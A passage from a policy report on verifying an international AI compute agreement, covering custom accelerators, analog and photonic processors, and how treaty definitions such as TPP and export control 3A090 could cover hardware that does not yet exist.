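| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC, 5 nm | 44 GB on the chip, or streamed from outside | Yes |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC, 6 nm | Mostly fixed in the circuit | No |

Counts at TSMC, on its packaging lines or at the memory makers would miss the first Groq chip. Inspectors would have to visit GlobalFoundries, where it was made, and an agreement covering such chips would also need to monitor other foundries with similar processes. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, so China could build this type of chip without the memory that limits Ascend production.

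Groq chips' small memory makes up for some of this. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which fits on one H100 but exceeds the combined memory of 300 Groq chips. Training it with a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights and the values that go with them, or 1.12 terabytes. That would fill nearly 4,900 Groq chips before they stored any intermediate results. A secret training cluster of Groq chips would therefore be very large for what it could do.

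Groq's chips may also suit re-execution. The compiler decides in advance when each operation will happen, so the same program should take the same time on every run. A verifier could predict how long a declared job should keep the chips busy and look for unexplained time. Because a model is spread over hundreds of chips, much of the data in the computation passes over links that a tap could reach. Groq's approach may become more widely used, since Nvidia licensed its technology in December 2025.

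*Cerebras.* The Cerebras processor is a single piece of silicon cut from a whole wafer, about 57 times the area of an H100 die. It has spare cores and routes data around defective ones, so nearly every wafer can become a working processor. This almost removes the yield problem that makes Ascend production hard to estimate. Inspectors at TSMC could count wafers, but counts of memory stacks or ordinary packaged chips would miss these processors.

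Each WSE-3 system draws about 23 kilowatts, so roughly 430 of them would reach the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably find a data centre. At a site of that size, inspectors could check the serial number of every processor rather than a sample. Taking one of these processors apart would be a much greater loss than destroying a single GPU.

Network taps would capture different evidence from a Cerebras wafer than from a GPU cluster. Traffic that would pass between dozens of GPUs stays inside the wafer, where no tap can reach it. But when Cerebras trains a model too large for the wafer, it keeps the weights in a separate memory unit, sends them to the wafer layer by layer, and sends the updates back. This traffic uses Ethernet, so a verifier could record it with fairly ordinary equipment. Inference is harder to observe if the whole model fits on the wafer, because the weights then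 cross the link only once.

### Could a chip be limited to inference?

An agreement might treat inference chips more leniently than training chips, but a product's name is poor evidence of what it can do. Google now sells the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. DataCenterNews gives pod sizes of 9,600 chips for the 8t and 1,152 for the 8i. The smaller pod makes the 8i less suitable for the largest training runs, but 1,152 accelerators with fast links are still a considerable cluster. Google also offers the 8tx, which combines the training chip with the inference system's low-latency network, for both training and inference.

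Inspectors therefore could not tell from counting dies at TSMC whether an 8t was going into a training pod or an 8tx. A registry would also have to record which network each chip is connected to, and inspectors would have to check this again after any rewiring.

Training requires a chip to run the model, calculate how each weight should change and store the new weights. A chip that only has slow links or lacks good training software could still train models badly, and a state might accept the delay. A physical limit, such as weights that the chip cannot change, would be stronger evidence that it cannot train models. Even then, inference chips could contribute to training by producing the answers in reinforcement learning while a smaller group of training chips updated the weights.

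### Chips with the model built in

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, removes that ability by building a model's weights into the circuit. Its HC1 chip, announced in February 2026, runs Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. The chip can produce about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. It cannot train Llama or run a different large model, no matter how its owner programs it.

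This could make verification unusually simple. Inspectors would give the same prompts to the chip and to a trusted copy of the approved model that uses the same rounding, then compare the answers. Since the main weights cannot change, one test at installation would remain valid as long as seals and spot checks showed that nobody had replaced the chip. A verifier would not need a running record of which model the chip used. The chip also has little room for a second model of similar size, because the first already fills a die about as large as an H100's.

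The HC1 has some writable memory, which holds the conversation and can also hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. An agreement would have to either prohibit adapters or require owners to declare them. Owners could also use the chip's answers to train another model on other hardware.

Factory checks would have to change as well. Taalas adapts its chip to a new model by changing only two of the layers printed on the wafer, so inspectors could concentrate on the masks (the patterns from which the factory prints the circuit) for those two layers. But a factory could store unfinished wafers and later complete them with a prohibited model, so inspectors would have to count the unfinished wafers too. If tests revealed a dangerous ability after the chips were in use, inspectors might have to collect the chips, because a software update could not replace the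 model.

A larger model would have to be split across many of these chips, and a verifier could tap the data passing between them. At eight billion parameters per chip, a trillion-parameter model would need 125. The method also suits only models that stay useful long enough to repay the cost of making the chips, but frontier developers replace their models every few months.

### One verification project or one for each maker?

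Custom chips probably need only a small extension of the existing designs for checks at the factory and at the edge of the data centre. TSMC's wafer records cover most of these chips, a gateway handles the same Ethernet traffic, and a power meter works once calibrated.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware checks will have to cope with many chip designs and network layouts. Inside the cluster, a verifier would need trusted reference values for the firmware, a way to read the links, a power calibration and a description of how the chip rounds numbers for each maker. Some of this work carries over between products. A program that imitates the TPU 8t's rounding should also work for the 8tx, which has the same chip, but a device that reads the 8t pod's links might not work on the 8tx's different network.

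Companies that design the whole system could also make changes faster. Google designs its own TPUs, motherboards and network, and it introduced four TPU systems in 2026. If Google agreed to add a guard processor or a tap, it would not have to persuade a separate chip supplier, whereas a data-centre owner that buys from Nvidia cannot redesign the GPU or its links.

The extra work becomes more serious as more companies make their own chips. Google has more than enough TPUs to justify a separate project, and Amazon probably has enough Trainium chips. A start-up with a few thousand chips does not have enough, so a verifier could rely on a complete count, a sealed perimeter and a gateway for its clusters, though it would know less about the work inside.

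## Would analog, photonic and other novel hardware escape verification?

Analog and photonic processors would escape two of the checks described so far. Noise makes each run slightly different, which rules out exact re-execution, and some of these machines have no separate operations for a counter to count. Network taps and staff interviews would still work. Large gains in efficiency could also hide a cluster from satellites, but the processors built so far are small, inefficient or limited to narrow tasks, and no developer is known to have trained a frontier model on them. Verification researchers have mostly ignored them. Ansari's review of 20 governance mechanisms, for example, leaves out neuromorphic, quantum and optical hardware.

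### How an analog memory array computes

A digital chip represents a number as a string of bits, while an analog computer represents it as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, and uses the laws of physics to do the arithmetic. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes arrays of resistive memory in which each cell stores one of a model's weights as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it.

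The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows of the array. The current through each cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up. The total current in a column is therefore one entry of a matrix product. Suppose the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts, the first column has conductances of 3 and 1 millisiemens, and the second has 1 and 4. The currents, in milliamps, are:

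first column = 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7

second column = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6

The array does all four multiplications at once, without fetching any weights from a separate memory.

Now suppose noise shifts each conductance up or down by 1%. In one run the four values might be 3.03, 1.01, 0.99 and 4.04. In the next run they might be 2.97, 1.01, 1.01 and 3.96.

| | First column | Second column |
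|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| Run 1 | 0.707 | 0.602 |
| Run 2 | 0.695 | 0.598 |

Both runs are close to the exact answer, but they disagree with each other, even though the owner changed nothing.

Some errors are permanent because cells differ slightly from one another and it is hard to set a conductance precisely. Ulmann and colleagues explain that engineers therefore cannot train a network once and copy its weights between analog devices. They have to train the model, or at least fine-tune it, on the machine that will run it, and may have to recalibrate it later because the conductances drift. Researchers call this "mortal computation" because what the model has learned is lost when its hardware fails.

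### Computing with light

A photonic chip can do the same multiplication with light. The input sets the brightness of a beam, the weight sets the fraction of light that gets through, and a detector adds up the light from several beams. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to set that fraction. A crossbar dims the beams with adjustable absorbers. A microring, a tiny loop beside the light's path, diverts light of one colour. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines them, so that the halves reinforce or cancel depending on the delay.

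Large photonic arrays lose a lot of light. In a mesh of interferometers with 64 rows and 64 columns, a beam may pass through 65 of them. If each absorbs about 5% of the light that reaches it, only about 3% remains, and this is split among 64 outputs. Doubling the mesh to 128 rows and columns would leave about 0.1%. Stronger lasers can make up for some of the loss, but they use more electricity.

Neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips are further from ordinary arithmetic. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, typically with artificial neurons that exchange short pulses. *Neuromorphic Computing* (Jung, Kalcher and colleagues, 2023) covers both electronic and photonic versions. Some neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi, are digital, so a verifier could still repeat their work exactly. Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical fluctuations that other designers try to suppress, and their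 circuits settle into random states with chosen probabilities. Two runs are supposed to differ even when the operator is honest, so a verifier could only check whether the results have the right statistics over many runs.

### Why converters limit the gain

Most of these processors have to exchange data with digital computers. In a photonic processor, a converter turns each digital input into a voltage and a modulator turns the voltage into light. After the computation, a detector turns the light into a current, an amplifier strengthens the signal, and another converter turns it into bits.

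An array with N rows and N columns does N² multiplications but needs only N conversions for its inputs and N for its outputs. A 16-by-16 array therefore does 8 multiplications per conversion, and a 128-by-128 array does 64. Larger arrays have less conversion overhead per multiplication, but they also lose more light. Fast microring arrays are also limited to about 100 rows, because each row needs its own colour and the chip has a limited number of usable colours.

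Precision also takes a lot of energy and chip area. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume the signal has to be 50 times as strong as the noise in the readout electronics just to match a digital system with 4-bit weights. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", where analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) take more energy and chip area than the analog computation itself.

These overheads reduce the expected advantage over GPUs. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that microrings could reach at most 15 trillion operations per second per watt, interferometers 10 trillion and crossbars 0.4 trillion. They call these estimates optimistic but realistic. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, 2025) put the latest GPUs at up to 4.5 trillion for 8-bit numbers. The best of the three photonic designs would be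 about three times as efficient as a GPU, but only with large arrays whose weights need no power to hold their values.

### What these machines have done

The processor most like a GPU comes from the American company Lightmatter, which published its results in Nature in April 2025. The company's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran well-known models for images, language and Atari games with nearly the accuracy of 32-bit digital hardware. The processor uses a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scaling factor. It performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts, including the power for its light.

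That is slow by current standards. A full rack of 64 processors does about 4,200 trillion operations per second, roughly the peak speed of four H100s, which can each do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The processors alone would draw about 5 kilowatts, so the rack would use at least as much electricity as the four H100s.

Kalinin and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, avoid most of the conversions. In their analog optical computer, the brightness of 16 tiny LEDs represents the values, and liquid-crystal panels hold the weights. Analog electronics repeatedly send the result back to the LEDs until the signals settle. Each round trip takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the tested models need about nine trips. The machine classified small images of digits and clothes and fitted simple curves, using models with 256 weights, or 4,096 when it ran 16 small models in turn. The team trained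 the models on a digital simulation of the machine.

They project that a larger version with 100 million weights would reach 500 trillion operations per second per watt, over 100 times the figure for GPUs. But that version would be about 400,000 times as large as the working prototype.

Researchers at Peking University built a resistive-memory chip that solves matrix equations instead of running neural networks. Ulmann and colleagues explain how solvers of this kind can correct their own errors. The analog circuit gives a rough answer, the system works out the remaining error, and the circuit solves for a correction. If each round removes 90% of the error, five rounds reduce it 100,000-fold. TrendForce's *Chinese Scientists Developed a Novel Chip, Crossing a Century-Old Hurdle* reports an improvement of that size over traditional analog computing. Peking University's *China’s analogue AI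 chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) describes the 1,000-fold speedup as something future improvements could achieve. The chip's tests included detecting wireless signals.

The most impressive measured gain comes from LightGen, a chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University with millions of photonic neurons. In *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it to generate, denoise and restyle images and to create 3D scenes. They measured speed and energy efficiency, from input to output, more than 100 times those of leading electronic chips. These gains apply to image tasks suited to the chip. In a review of the field, SJTU OPTICompt Lab, the group behind LightGen, describes a trade-off between speed and task complexity in photonic chips.

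Training on such hardware is much rarer. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024) describes the largest example, which trained models with more than a billion parameters, including Transformers, the type behind most language models. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the error back through the weights of each layer. The experiment instead sent the error to each layer through a fixed random matrix. An optical unit did the multiplications by this matrix and electronic hardware did the rest, so the optical part never had to store the changing weights.

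| Hardware | Task | Precision | Speed or efficiency | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Image, language and game models | 16-bit shared-scale format | 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt | Inference |
| Microsoft's optical computer | Small images and simple curves | 9-bit weights | 500 trillion per watt, projected | Inference |
| Peking University's solver | Matrix equations | Comparable to digital | 1,000 times a GPU's speed, projected | Neither |
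| LightGen | Image generation | – | Over 100 times electronic chips, measured | Inference |
| 2024 hybrid system | Language and image models | – | 50 trillion per watt, for random multiplications only | Training |

The billion-parameter models in the 2024 experiment are about a thousandth the size of the one Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips. Larger runs would face obstacles. Backpropagation usually needs extra circuits on analog hardware, and small mismatches between devices distort the calculated weight changes. Training also rewrites the weights constantly, which uses a lot of energy and wears out resistive memory.

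Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation, which runs the same circuit twice. The outputs settle freely in the first run, and a weak force pushes them towards the correct answer in the second. Each weight then changes according to the difference between the two runs at its own location, so the system need not send errors back through the network.

More recent work still concentrates on inference. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the German company Q.ANT demonstrated a photonic processor in November 2026 that runs a large language model together with an AMD GPU. Developers can move some mathematical operations from the GPU to the photonic chip. Q.ANT plans to sell commercial systems in the second half of 2027.

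### Can a verifier repeat analog work?

An exact rerun of analog work is usually impossible. Converters can hide some of the noise by rounding the result. For example, if a 4-bit converter divides the range from 0 to 1 milliamp into 16 steps, both runs in the table of noisy results become 11 and 10. But a value near the boundary between two steps can round differently from one run to the next. If runs typically differ by 0.006 milliamps and each step is 0.0625 milliamps wide, this will happen to about one output in ten. A layer with 4,096 outputs would then have about 400 mismatches, and later layers would compound them.

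Lightmatter's accuracy results do not change this, because a model can classify a film review correctly on every run even if its internal numbers differ each time. A solver that corrects its own errors is an exception, because it could keep correcting until the remaining error was too small to affect most digits of its output. The extra rounds of correction would take time and energy, and this method does not yet cover a whole neural network.

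A verifier can match results from Nvidia hardware exactly by using the same type of chip as the prover, but this would help much less with analog chips. The verifier's analog chip would have its own errors, and the prover would have adjusted the weights to suit a different device. The verifier could avoid that problem by rerunning the computation on the prover's own chip, but would then have to trust hardware from the prover.

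A digital simulation of the prover's machine is more promising. On the image tests, Microsoft's machine chose the same label as its simulation for 99.8% of the inputs, compared with roughly 98% of tokens that matched in Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Nvidia chips. However, the image models had only ten possible answers, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Curve fitting, which outputs a continuous number, was more sensitive to noise, and the researchers averaged up to 11 runs to smooth the results.

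Averaging divides random noise by the square root of the number of runs, so 11 runs would cut it by about 70%. Averaging would not remove drift or permanent differences between devices. The verifier would have to measure both for each machine and keep the measurements up to date. A prover could also exaggerate either one to get a wider tolerance.

A verifier could instead check smaller pieces of the computation. If the processor recorded the digital inputs and outputs of a few randomly chosen arrays, a trusted computer could repeat each of those multiplications from the recorded inputs, allowing only for the noise of one array. It could then repeat the digital steps between arrays exactly. Errors would not build up from layer to layer, because each check would start from recorded values.

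This works only if the processor converts its signals to digital form between layers, as Lightmatter's does. Designers want to remove those conversions because they waste energy, but each one they remove leaves a verifier with less data to record. In Microsoft's machine, the signals stay analog as they go round the loop, and the system reads out only the final state.

### What an operation counter would count

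A GPU's counters record how many operations it has performed. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that also suggests measuring what share of all instructions are multiplications and additions, because that share is unusually high in AI work. An analog array can multiply a whole matrix in response to one command, so neither measure would be much use to a verifier who didn't know the array's size.

For a processor with converters, the verifier could count conversions instead. Lightmatter's processor has four arrays, each with 128 rows and 128 columns, and each weight accounts for one multiplication and one addition. Its stated speed therefore corresponds to about 500 million sets of inputs per second:

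4 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 65.5 trillion operations per second

A counter on the converters could record how many sets of inputs the chip processed, and an inspector could check the size of the arrays. If the owner ran the arrays partly empty, the count would be too high rather than too low.

Microsoft's machine has no clock, and its signals change continuously until they settle. The team describes the process as a series of iterations, but the machine's readout samples about eight times too slowly to distinguish them. A meter could record how often and for how long the machine ran. Converting those records into a number of operations would depend on a chosen convention, so legal limits on operations need a separate rule for such hardware.

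Checks at the edge of the data centre would change very little. Each Lightmatter server contains two ordinary Intel processors, and developers program it with the same software tools they use for GPUs. Customers' requests and the model's answers still enter and leave as digital data, so a gateway could record them.

One method for checking what is in a server's memory fills the memory with random data. It would be less suitable for resistive memory, which can be rewritten only a limited number of times, so frequent checks could wear out the chip. The same limit might help an agreement that allowed only inference, because heavy training would shorten the life of a chip that stored its weights in resistive memory.

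### Could older factories make them?

Many novel processors could come from factories that inspectors do not watch. Optical parts cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they guide, which is about 1.5 micrometres in many designs. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that a single optical weight takes up 500 to 4,000 square micrometres. The most advanced lithography machines would barely shrink it. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that Lightmatter and Lightelligence's Singapore team both used standard chipmaking processes, so existing factories could expand production.

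Microsoft's machine uses even more ordinary parts. Kalinin and colleagues built it from consumer-grade components, and the LEDs, detectors and light modulators all have established suppliers. Counting high-bandwidth memory would not help either, because the machine stores its weights in the light modulators.

But because the parts are large, a state would need many chips. Matching the peak 16-bit speed of one H100 would take about 15 Lightmatter processors, which together contain 60 photonic dies of about 350 square millimetres each. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 600,000 of these dies. At about 166 dies per wafer, that is some 3,600 wafers, compared with about 160 for the H100s, assuming no defects in either case. Each Lightmatter processor also contains 50 billion transistors, more than half as many as an H100, so making the electronics would also require a capable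 factory.

Microsoft's design would need a similar effort. Kalinin and colleagues estimate 50 to 1,000 optical modules for models with 0.1 to 2 billion weights. At the same ratio, a model with a trillion weights would need about 500,000 modules, each about four centimetres across, and someone would have to assemble, align and test them all. The parts are common, but an order for hundreds of thousands of matched sets would be hard to explain as ordinary display equipment.

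Inspectors at TSMC would see none of this, so a verifier would have to watch other suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become more feasible as violations require less computing power, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. They note that a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Baker and colleagues' verification layers that rely on people would also still work. A secret photonic project would need optical engineers, chip designers and programmers with unusual skills. They might attract attention if they suddenly disappeared from conferences and journals, although a state that began with a small research group could avoid attention for some time.

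### How much harder would a cluster be to find?

A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a 10-megawatt cluster's power draw to 1 megawatt, below the level that satellites reliably detect, and inspectors would have many more sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 1 megawatt, compared with 335 to 1,325 that draw more than 10 megawatts.

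With a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, the cluster would draw 100 kilowatts, about as much as a medium-sized commercial customer. There are millions of such customers, so even perfect electricity records would be of little use for finding the cluster without another clue.

A more efficient processor does not reduce a whole site's power by the same factor, however. If arithmetic uses a share c of the electricity and becomes g times as efficient, the site still needs this fraction of its original power:

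remaining power = (1 − c) + c ÷ g

Lightmatter notes that moving data and fetching it from memory use at least as much energy as the computation. If arithmetic accounts for half of the total, making it a hundred times more energy-efficient still leaves 50.5% of the original power, so the 10-megawatt site would draw about 5 megawatts. To reduce the power tenfold, designers would also have to cut the energy used for moving data. Arrays that keep the weights in place reduce some of that movement, but the site would still need to store data, cool the equipment and exchange results between processors.

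Current photonic hardware makes a cluster easier to find, if anything. The 150,000 Lightmatter processors needed to match 10,000 H100s would draw about 12 megawatts before counting the servers around them. Some electronic analog chips appear more energy-efficient. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list IBM's Hermes chip at 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt, about twice the figure that Kalinin and colleagues give for GPUs. That compares a single chip with a complete system, so the real advantage may be smaller.

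### How urgent is the problem?

Past attempts to commercialise optical computing suggest that verifiers have time. *Photonic advantage of optical encoders* notes that researchers built optical neural networks in the 1990s, but progress stalled, partly because the components were large and had to be aligned precisely. In 2020, insideHPC's *Lightmatter Introduces Optical Processor to Speed Compute for Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* reported that Lightmatter had announced a photonic processor for AI inference. Lightmatter published its Nature results nearly five years later, and it now describes that work as a look ahead while it concentrates on links between chips. Its October 2026 announcement was about optical links and their lasers (Lightmatter, 2026). These links carry data but do no AI arithmetic.

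Optical training has also moved more slowly than its developers hoped. *Light-in-the-loop* (2020) introduced what its developers called the first optical accelerator for training neural networks and predicted calculations with more than a trillion parameters. By 2024, the largest published models trained this way had just over a billion. Even the TPU, a digital chip funded by Google and made by TSMC, took about ten years from its first use in 2015 to supply a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

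These delays are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. The optical networks of the 1990s had no large market, while anyone who could halve the cost of running AI models today would have customers immediately. Models also now work with 4-bit numbers, which suit analog hardware much better than the 32-bit numbers of a decade ago. AI systems that help design chips could also shorten the next attempt.

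An agreement could also increase the incentive to develop such hardware. If inspectors counted every GPU, a state that wanted to cheat would have a reason to pay for processors that civilian buyers found too expensive or awkward to use. It could train a model on declared chips, then secretly run a copy on analog ones. Ulmann and colleagues report that inference can account for more than 90% of a model's total energy use and cost, so running the copy in secret would hide a large share of the work.

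Some of these arguments depend on gains that nobody has shown on a large language model. LightGen's hundredfold advantage applies to certain image tasks, Microsoft's is a projection, and Q.ANT's system still needs a GPU. For an agreement that lasts into the 2030s, it would be sensible to start tracking the companies that make complete analog processors while there are still so few. In the next few years, though, a state that wanted hidden computing power would get far more of it from smuggled Nvidia chips or undeclared Ascend dies.

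## How could an agreement define and admit chips that do not exist yet?

A limit on the number of operations in a training run applies to any digital chip, including chips not yet designed. Definitions of hardware become outdated much faster. The US export rule for AI chips covers "digital processing units", and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, excludes chips made with older processes, so some analog and photonic machines could fall outside both. An agreement could close this gap by requiring new hardware to stay switched off until the parties can check it. That would be expensive for chip owners, and under MIRI's draft either the United States or China could veto it.

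### Four units for a limit

An agreement can limit the total number of operations in a training run. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act does this by placing extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The total means the same thing on any digital chip, but nobody can confirm it until the run ends, and existing laws rely on developers to report it.

Operations per second measure a cluster's capacity rather than the size of a run, so a limit on them can apply before any run begins. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. H100-equivalents express a cluster's speed as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Total processing performance (TPP) also weights operations by precision, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

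MIRI's draft combines these units. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. The cluster threshold supports the limits on training runs, because 16 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

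Koopmanschap and Barten compare these limits with those in three other proposals: *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table's conversions to H100s assume 16-bit arithmetic.

| Proposal | Total operations: monitored or licensed above | Total operations: prohibited above | Cluster speed: monitored or licensed above | Cluster speed: prohibited above |
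|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ per second (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ per second (10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁸ per second (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ per second (100,000 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10²⁵ | – | – |

The prohibited totals differ by a factor of 1,000. The largest cluster Aguirre would allow could reach his prohibited total in about four months at full speed, while the largest allowed by Miotti and colleagues would need just over three years to reach theirs, so inspectors would have much less time to notice a violation under Aguirre's limits.

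### How to calculate TPP

The basic step in AI arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count this as two operations. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the longer of the two inputs. For the H100, this gives:

TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

If a chip supports several precisions, its highest score counts. The H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so it scores about the same at both precisions. The table's figures for the Ascend chips are approximate, based on specified performance of about 0.8 H100s for the 910C and half an H100 for the 950DT.

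| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 790 | 16 | 12,700 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Lightmatter's photonic processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,050 |

US export control 3A090 uses this measure. As published in the Federal Register (2025), it places its strictest controls on data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic die, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the main limit. The H100 and both Ascends are far above 4,800, so the formula works for Chinese digital chips.

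### Does 3A090 cover analog and photonic chips?

The rule covers "Integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" that meet its performance limits. A note lists examples, including GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, in-memory processors and application-specific chips. Google's TPU therefore qualifies, as does a digital chip that computes inside its memory.

An analog memory array is harder to classify. It is an in-memory processor, a type the note names, but its maker could argue that the array is not a digital processing unit. A regulator could reply that the converters and control circuits around the array are digital. The text supports both readings, so an agreement that copied it would leave the dispute to whoever interpreted the treaty.

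The formula also requires a bit length, which a voltage or a beam of light does not have, so it would have to use the precision of the converters instead. Lightmatter's processor has a stated 16-bit format, but its TPP of about 1,050 is below even the lower limit of 1,600. Microsoft's optical computer has no countable operations while its signals settle, and its separate LEDs and liquid-crystal panels do not form an integrated circuit.

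Performance density works even less well, because its formula counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type found in advanced chips. A processor made entirely with older, planar transistors would be counted as having zero area, so the formula would give no density.

MIRI's draft has a similar gap. It counts only "advanced computer chips" as AI chips, and limits those to chips made on processes of 28 nanometres or better, although its definition is otherwise broad and mentions hardware that owners could repurpose for AI. Optical parts gain little from such processes, so a photonic processor from an older factory could fall outside the definition, and a large cluster of these processors would then escape the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The draft's commentary is broader and would require monitoring of any chips that could run AI above the limit.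 Negotiators would need to put that principle into the treaty text.

The draft's definition of a training run is better suited to new hardware. It covers any computational process that adjusts a model's parameters, whether by gradient-based learning or another method. Training on optical or analog hardware would count, although the parties would still need a rule for converting that training into a number of operations.

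Inspectors could time a new processor and an H100 on the same tasks, instead of counting operations, and use the ratio of their speeds as the new processor's H100-equivalent score. They would need several tasks, because a photonic chip might be extremely fast at generating images and useless for language. Using the highest score would stop an owner from using a specialised chip's poor results on other tasks to lower its rating. The owner could still slow the machine down for the test, so inspectors would also have to examine how it works.

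*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which defines chemical weapons by purpose as well as listing particular substances. The convention bans a new poison intended as a weapon even before anyone adds it to a list. An AI agreement could likewise cover all hardware capable of large-scale AI work and use a list of known chips for everyday inspections. The broad definition would create more disputes than a list alone, since the same hardware may have many harmless uses.

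### Why equal scores can mislead

Two chips with the same TPP can do different numbers of operations per second. A chip with the H100's TPP that works in 4-bit arithmetic does twice as many operations per second as an H100 working in 8 bits. Sixteen such chips at half speed would reach the draft's prohibited total in one year instead of two. Huawei already has a 4-bit format for pre-training, so such a chip is plausible.

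The draft partly allows for this in how it measures the computation in a training run. It uses the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit operations therefore doesn't lower the count, while 32-bit operations count double. But the draft measures a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents, which it defines by both 16-bit speed and TPP. These two measures can give different results for a chip that is unusually fast at low precision, so the treaty would have to specify which one applies.

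Memory bandwidth can matter as much as arithmetic speed. To write one token for a single user, a chip typically has to read all the model's active weights. If those weights take up 70 gigabytes, memory that supplies 3,500 gigabytes per second allows at most 50 tokens per second, while memory that supplies 1,000 allows about 14. Two chips with the same TPP could differ this much.

An agreement that counted only TPP would also underestimate how useful Huawei's 950DT is for inference. The chip has half the TPP of an H100, but its memory is about as fast.

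A US rule in the Federal Register (2026) already includes memory in its test, allowing case-by-case review of some exports to China if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. MIRI's draft uses memory capacity instead, counting a cluster as large if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. An agreement could limit speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, but each added limit is another threshold that designers could stay just below.

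### Can imperfect thresholds still work?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that an agreement can define chips that do not exist yet, and offers the US export-control classification 3A090 as a proof of concept. Before October 2023, companies could legally sell chips designed to avoid the US limits. After regulators rewrote the definition, widespread smuggling replaced legal avoidance, which suggests that the new definition covered the chips buyers wanted.

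The rewrite removed the original four-part test and introduced simpler categories, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The United States could make this substantial change alone, but under an agreement, the state that benefited from a loophole would also have a say in whether to close it.

A treaty would also face a harder test than export controls do. The calculation of TPP starts from the highest performance a manufacturer advertises, which works when Nvidia is trying to sell a chip. A state that built a processor for its own secret use would not advertise its performance. And 3A090's success so far has been with conventional digital chips, so it is weak evidence that the definition would catch analog ones.

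Aarne and Petrie also answer the objection that better algorithms will make fixed limits obsolete. MIRI's draft cites a historical estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieve today. Aarne and Petrie reply that developers with large clusters benefit from the same improvements, so they should stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. If so, an agreement would need to govern only the frontier as it advances.

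That reply works if the agreement aims to keep the most capable developers under supervision, but not for MIRI's draft, which aims to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous level of capability, even if others are far ahead. Under that aim, the limits have to fall as algorithms improve, and smaller and less conventional hardware increasingly matters.

Aarne and Petrie would renegotiate the thresholds continually and set the registration threshold fairly low, because a registry costs little and lets inspectors add checks later. They would probably exempt consumer graphics chips but watch for stockpiling. A low threshold would also suit novel hardware, since inspectors could learn about an analog processor, for example, while it was still too weak to matter.

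### Treating an unknown chip as an AI chip

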